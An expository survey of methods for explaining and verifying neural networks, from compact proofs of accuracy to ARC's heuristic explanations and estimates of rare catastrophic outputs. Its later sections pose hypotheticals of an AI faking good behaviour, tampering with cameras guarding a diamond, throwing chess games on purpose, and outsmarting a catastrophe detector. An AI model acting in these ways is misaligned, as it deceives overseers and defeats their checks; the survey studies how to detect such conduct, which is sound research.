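Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used abductive explanations to audit medical classifiers. Doctors treat some combinations of symptoms as sufficient for a diagnosis. In place of doctors' rules, the researchers used combinations of findings that always came with a positive diagnosis in the training data. When a patient had such a combination, they counted the model's diagnosis as aligned only if every abductive explanation of that diagnosis included the combination.

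All the models tested gave these patients the expected diagnosis, but often for other reasons. In a breast cancer dataset, 180 patients had the combination, and the best of three models was aligned on only about 14% of them. In a heart disease dataset, the models were misaligned on between 6% and 14% of 37 patients, or only two to five people.

The labels in the breast cancer result look reversed. The paper's 357 "positive" cases match the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset, and the combination includes having few indentations in the outline of the cell nuclei. If so, the supposed critical symptom is a sign that the patient does not have cancer. An abductive explanation guarantees that certain facts fix the output, but the critic still has to know what the output stands for.

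The standard is also very strict, because a model that has two sufficient reasons for a correct diagnosis fails if only one of them matches the doctor's. Sonna and Grastien acknowledge this and propose accepting a diagnosis if at least one explanation includes the critical combination.

These models were easy to check completely. The breast cancer models used eight yes-or-no features, so there were only 256 possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. With 100 such features there would be about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to try one by one, so a guarantee would need a way to cover many inputs at once.

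### Proving a network's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove such guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention layer with one head, and no MLPs. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one and compare the result with what a shorter proof guarantees.

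The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention.

A proof here consists of a program that calculates a score from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that proves any network of this design has a true accuracy of at least this score. The researchers measured a proof's length by how much calculation the program needs, and compared 102 strategies. The table gives average results for some of them.

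| Proof strategy | What it uses about the network | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths from input to output | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention depends mainly on the size of a number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | Also, that a few simple patterns describe most of these two parts | 61.0% | 2 million |

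The cubic proof needs so much less computation because it checks only simple sequences with at most three different numbers. Take all the simple sequences built from a longer sequence's numbers that keep its largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the longer sequence, because of how attention averages its inputs.

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, since a proof must assume the worst about anything it does not compute exactly. Suppose that, on every input, one of two parts of a network adds 10 to a score and the other adds 0, but which part adds 10 varies. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The researchers used a technique to move the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without it, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to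 34.9%, while the proof took about as much computation.

More faithful explanations also tended to give better guarantees. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among the 151 networks, those for which this is closer to the truth tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same type. A critic could therefore grade an explanation by the guarantee it leads to rather than by whether it sounds right.

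### Noise that nobody can explain

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover effects with no known pattern. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained effects each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by a total of 1, which is more than the lead itself. With 10,000 effects of 0.001 each, the typical total is still about 0.1, but the worst case is 10. Attribution graphs contain many unexplained effects of this kind, called error terms, so proving anything from a graph would be difficult for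 the same reason.

A proof that takes little compute is also a poor way to estimate accuracy. A network that is right 99.92% of the time would make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, and a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%. The cubic proof guarantees only 95.3%, but that guarantee is certain, and the critic also learns whether the explanation holds up.

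Later work has mainly used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two explanations of how certain networks do algebra into proofs, one its own and one from earlier work. Its own explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs, and the paper argues that previous explanations were incomplete.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies a similar standard to networks that add numbers and take the remainder. One well-known earlier explanation of these networks did not cover the MLP, and another described it by listing its output for every input. Such a list is perfectly accurate but saves no work, so it fails this standard. The paper instead interprets the MLP as approximating an integral by adding up many small pieces.

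*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. So far the examples are small networks doing mathematical tasks, where a correct answer is easy to define.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. But if we treat the digits as random, 1/10 is the obvious estimate, and mathematicians expect it to be right.

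ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It involves assuming that a system has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and making the best estimate on that basis. For the 100 unexplained effects, this means assuming that their signs are random, which gives an estimated total of about 0.1. ARC reports that a heuristic explanation of the number-picking networks produced estimates much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did.

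Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong. The estimate that a car fails once in a million cases is reasonable until someone points out that snow blinds both sensors. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search would find any such structure. A critic who relies on the estimate therefore also relies on the search, which matters most if somebody has hidden something in the network.

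### Measuring an explanation in bits

To judge heuristic explanations, ARC asks how surprising a behaviour remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The measure is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the arbitrary details in the explanation, at one bit for each choice between two equally likely options. A lower total is better.

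ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves feed into a final gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so each output is a coin toss | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for 75% of random inputs | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 | 107.25 |
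| In addition, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which raises the 75% to 78.125% | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 | 107.17 |
| In addition, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates looks almost useless by itself, because it takes 15 bits to state and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. It becomes valuable only when combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs. A search that accepted only large immediate improvements might have discarded it.

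The final explanation in this example is a proof, but the same accounting works for explanations that leave some surprise. It also penalises explanations that fit the evidence because their author added a special assumption for each awkward fact.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more practical standard. Running a network on N random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of

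variance of the output / N

ARC wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same computing time, by reasoning from an explanation of the network. It calls the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. If the output is 1 when a separate detector classifies the system's action as catastrophic, and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

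The gains would be largest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but ARC estimates that finding the probability of each condition separately would take only about 3 million in total.

ARC allows the explanation to be about as long as the network's list of weights. An explanation that long could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires it to help with questions chosen at random. The algorithm must also deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on 100 observed inputs and the algorithm has no explanation of why, it is not allowed to assume that the network outputs 1 on other inputs.

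ARC would have a second algorithm build such an explanation during training, updating it with each change to the weights, rather than expect anyone to find one in a finished network. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would be well worth it, even if this doubled the cost of training.

By late 2025, ARC had an algorithm for estimating how often a random direction falls on the positive side of several random planes at once. ARC also reported early results for networks with random weights and partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

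### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) published the full results for random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied networks made only of MLP layers. Their algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any input.

The algorithm describes the distribution of activations at each layer with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much activations vary and how far they rise and fall together. Higher orders measure departures from the normal distribution. At each layer, the algorithm calculates how the weights and the activation function change these numbers, and it drops all cumulants above a chosen order, K. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide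 random MLPs*, the general method dates from 2022, but ARC found the details that make it accurate only after setting out to beat sampling.

Most experiments used networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. At that width, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations when the network had two hidden layers, and 10–100 times smaller when it had four. Sampling's squared error halves when the number of samples doubles, so sampling would need about 1,000 times as many samples to match the two-layer result.

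With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. In theory, it should do better than sampling in wider networks. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently large width n and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used a non-polynomial one. The width needed to beat sampling may also grow with the number of layers, so we can conclude little from the proof about networks that are both deep and narrow.

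The researchers used an algorithm to estimate how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, which is a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. A tester who ran the network that many times without seeing the event could conclude only that it happens less than once in about 1,900 runs. The algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%, and it still beat the other methods at probabilities almost 100 times smaller.

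This is a large improvement, but the two figures support different claims. The sampling bound holds for any system if the samples are representative. The algorithm's error is an average over networks with random weights, and someone could choose weights for which the algorithm is badly wrong.

Training also chooses weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the method's accuracy guarantees do not extend to partly trained networks.

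Even tiny trained networks have proved difficult to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, whereas language models have billions. 4o4-ai's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

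### Whether such explanations can be found

ARC's programme depends on two assumptions, which its executive director sets out in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so an automatic search could explain whatever training produces.

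Christiano thinks the first is very likely true, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have studied. Critics, including a former ARC researcher, are less sure. One of their examples is the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians generally believe it, but ARC looked for a simple argument that it should be true and did not find one. If the conjecture is true for no simple reason, some regularities in networks might have no simple explanation either.

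Christiano thinks the second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He adds that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard. A reader replied that a private tool had already calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights, but nobody appears to have confirmed this independently. Even if the reader is right, handling a few small networks one by one would not show whether an automatic search can handle large ones.

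Another objection is that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appeared together in its training data, and they appeared together for historical reasons. An explanation therefore has to include some facts of this kind without explaining them. But if it can include "Obama follows Barack" unexplained, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", and a critic would learn nothing about whether the model is only pretending.

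ARC proposes that an explanation should accept only simple facts about the data and derive the model's behaviour from them. For example, it could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that the model always behaves well, because stating that claim requires specifying the model, which makes it about as complicated as the model itself. This distinction is sensible, but ARC has not yet tested it and plans to do so only once it can explain networks that perform purely mathematical tasks.

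The critics also worry that a search for explanations would waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. The shortest explanation of both facts is gravity, so a search that rewards short explanations might use its computation to rediscover Newton's laws instead of looking for deception. ARC used to think it would have to specify which facts were worth explaining. It now wants one explanation of everything the model has learned, about as large as the model, and would use extra computation to explain finer details when someone asks a particular question. This avoids having to choose what matters, but it is a much more ambitious target.

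An explanation that relies on an agent's goals can predict the evidence correctly and still miss deception. We can explain why shops have food in the morning by saying that competent staff want to stock the shelves, without tracing every delivery. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and its cameras show the diamond in place. We could explain the images in the same way, by saying that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, but this explanation works equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras.

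There is also a practical obstacle, because an explanation built during training has to start when training starts. A company that fine-tunes a model it trained years ago would have no explanation to extend, and might have to train a new model from scratch.

### A critic that is not a person

In every earlier case, a person could read the explanation, but ARC expects that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The critic would then have to be a program that takes the explanation and a question and returns a number.

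In a discussion of his post, Christiano illustrates this with a hypothetical chess-playing AI that sometimes plays badly on purpose. The AI would never output a statement that it isn't trying, but someone could estimate its chance of winning from a given position, and the estimate would be lower in the games it was about to throw. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something seriously wrong, without carrying out the investigation.

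People would still have to choose the questions, describe the situations in which the system will operate, and build the detector that determines what counts as a catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. An accurate estimate of how often the detector will flag a catastrophe would then be falsely reassuring.

People also could not rely on their own judgement of whether the explanation makes sense. They could compare its estimates with what the system does when run, as Wu and colleagues did by running their small networks about 17 billion times. For a large model, they could do this only for fairly common events. To trust the estimate for an event too rare to sample, they would have to assume that the explanation is as good for that event as for the events they can check.
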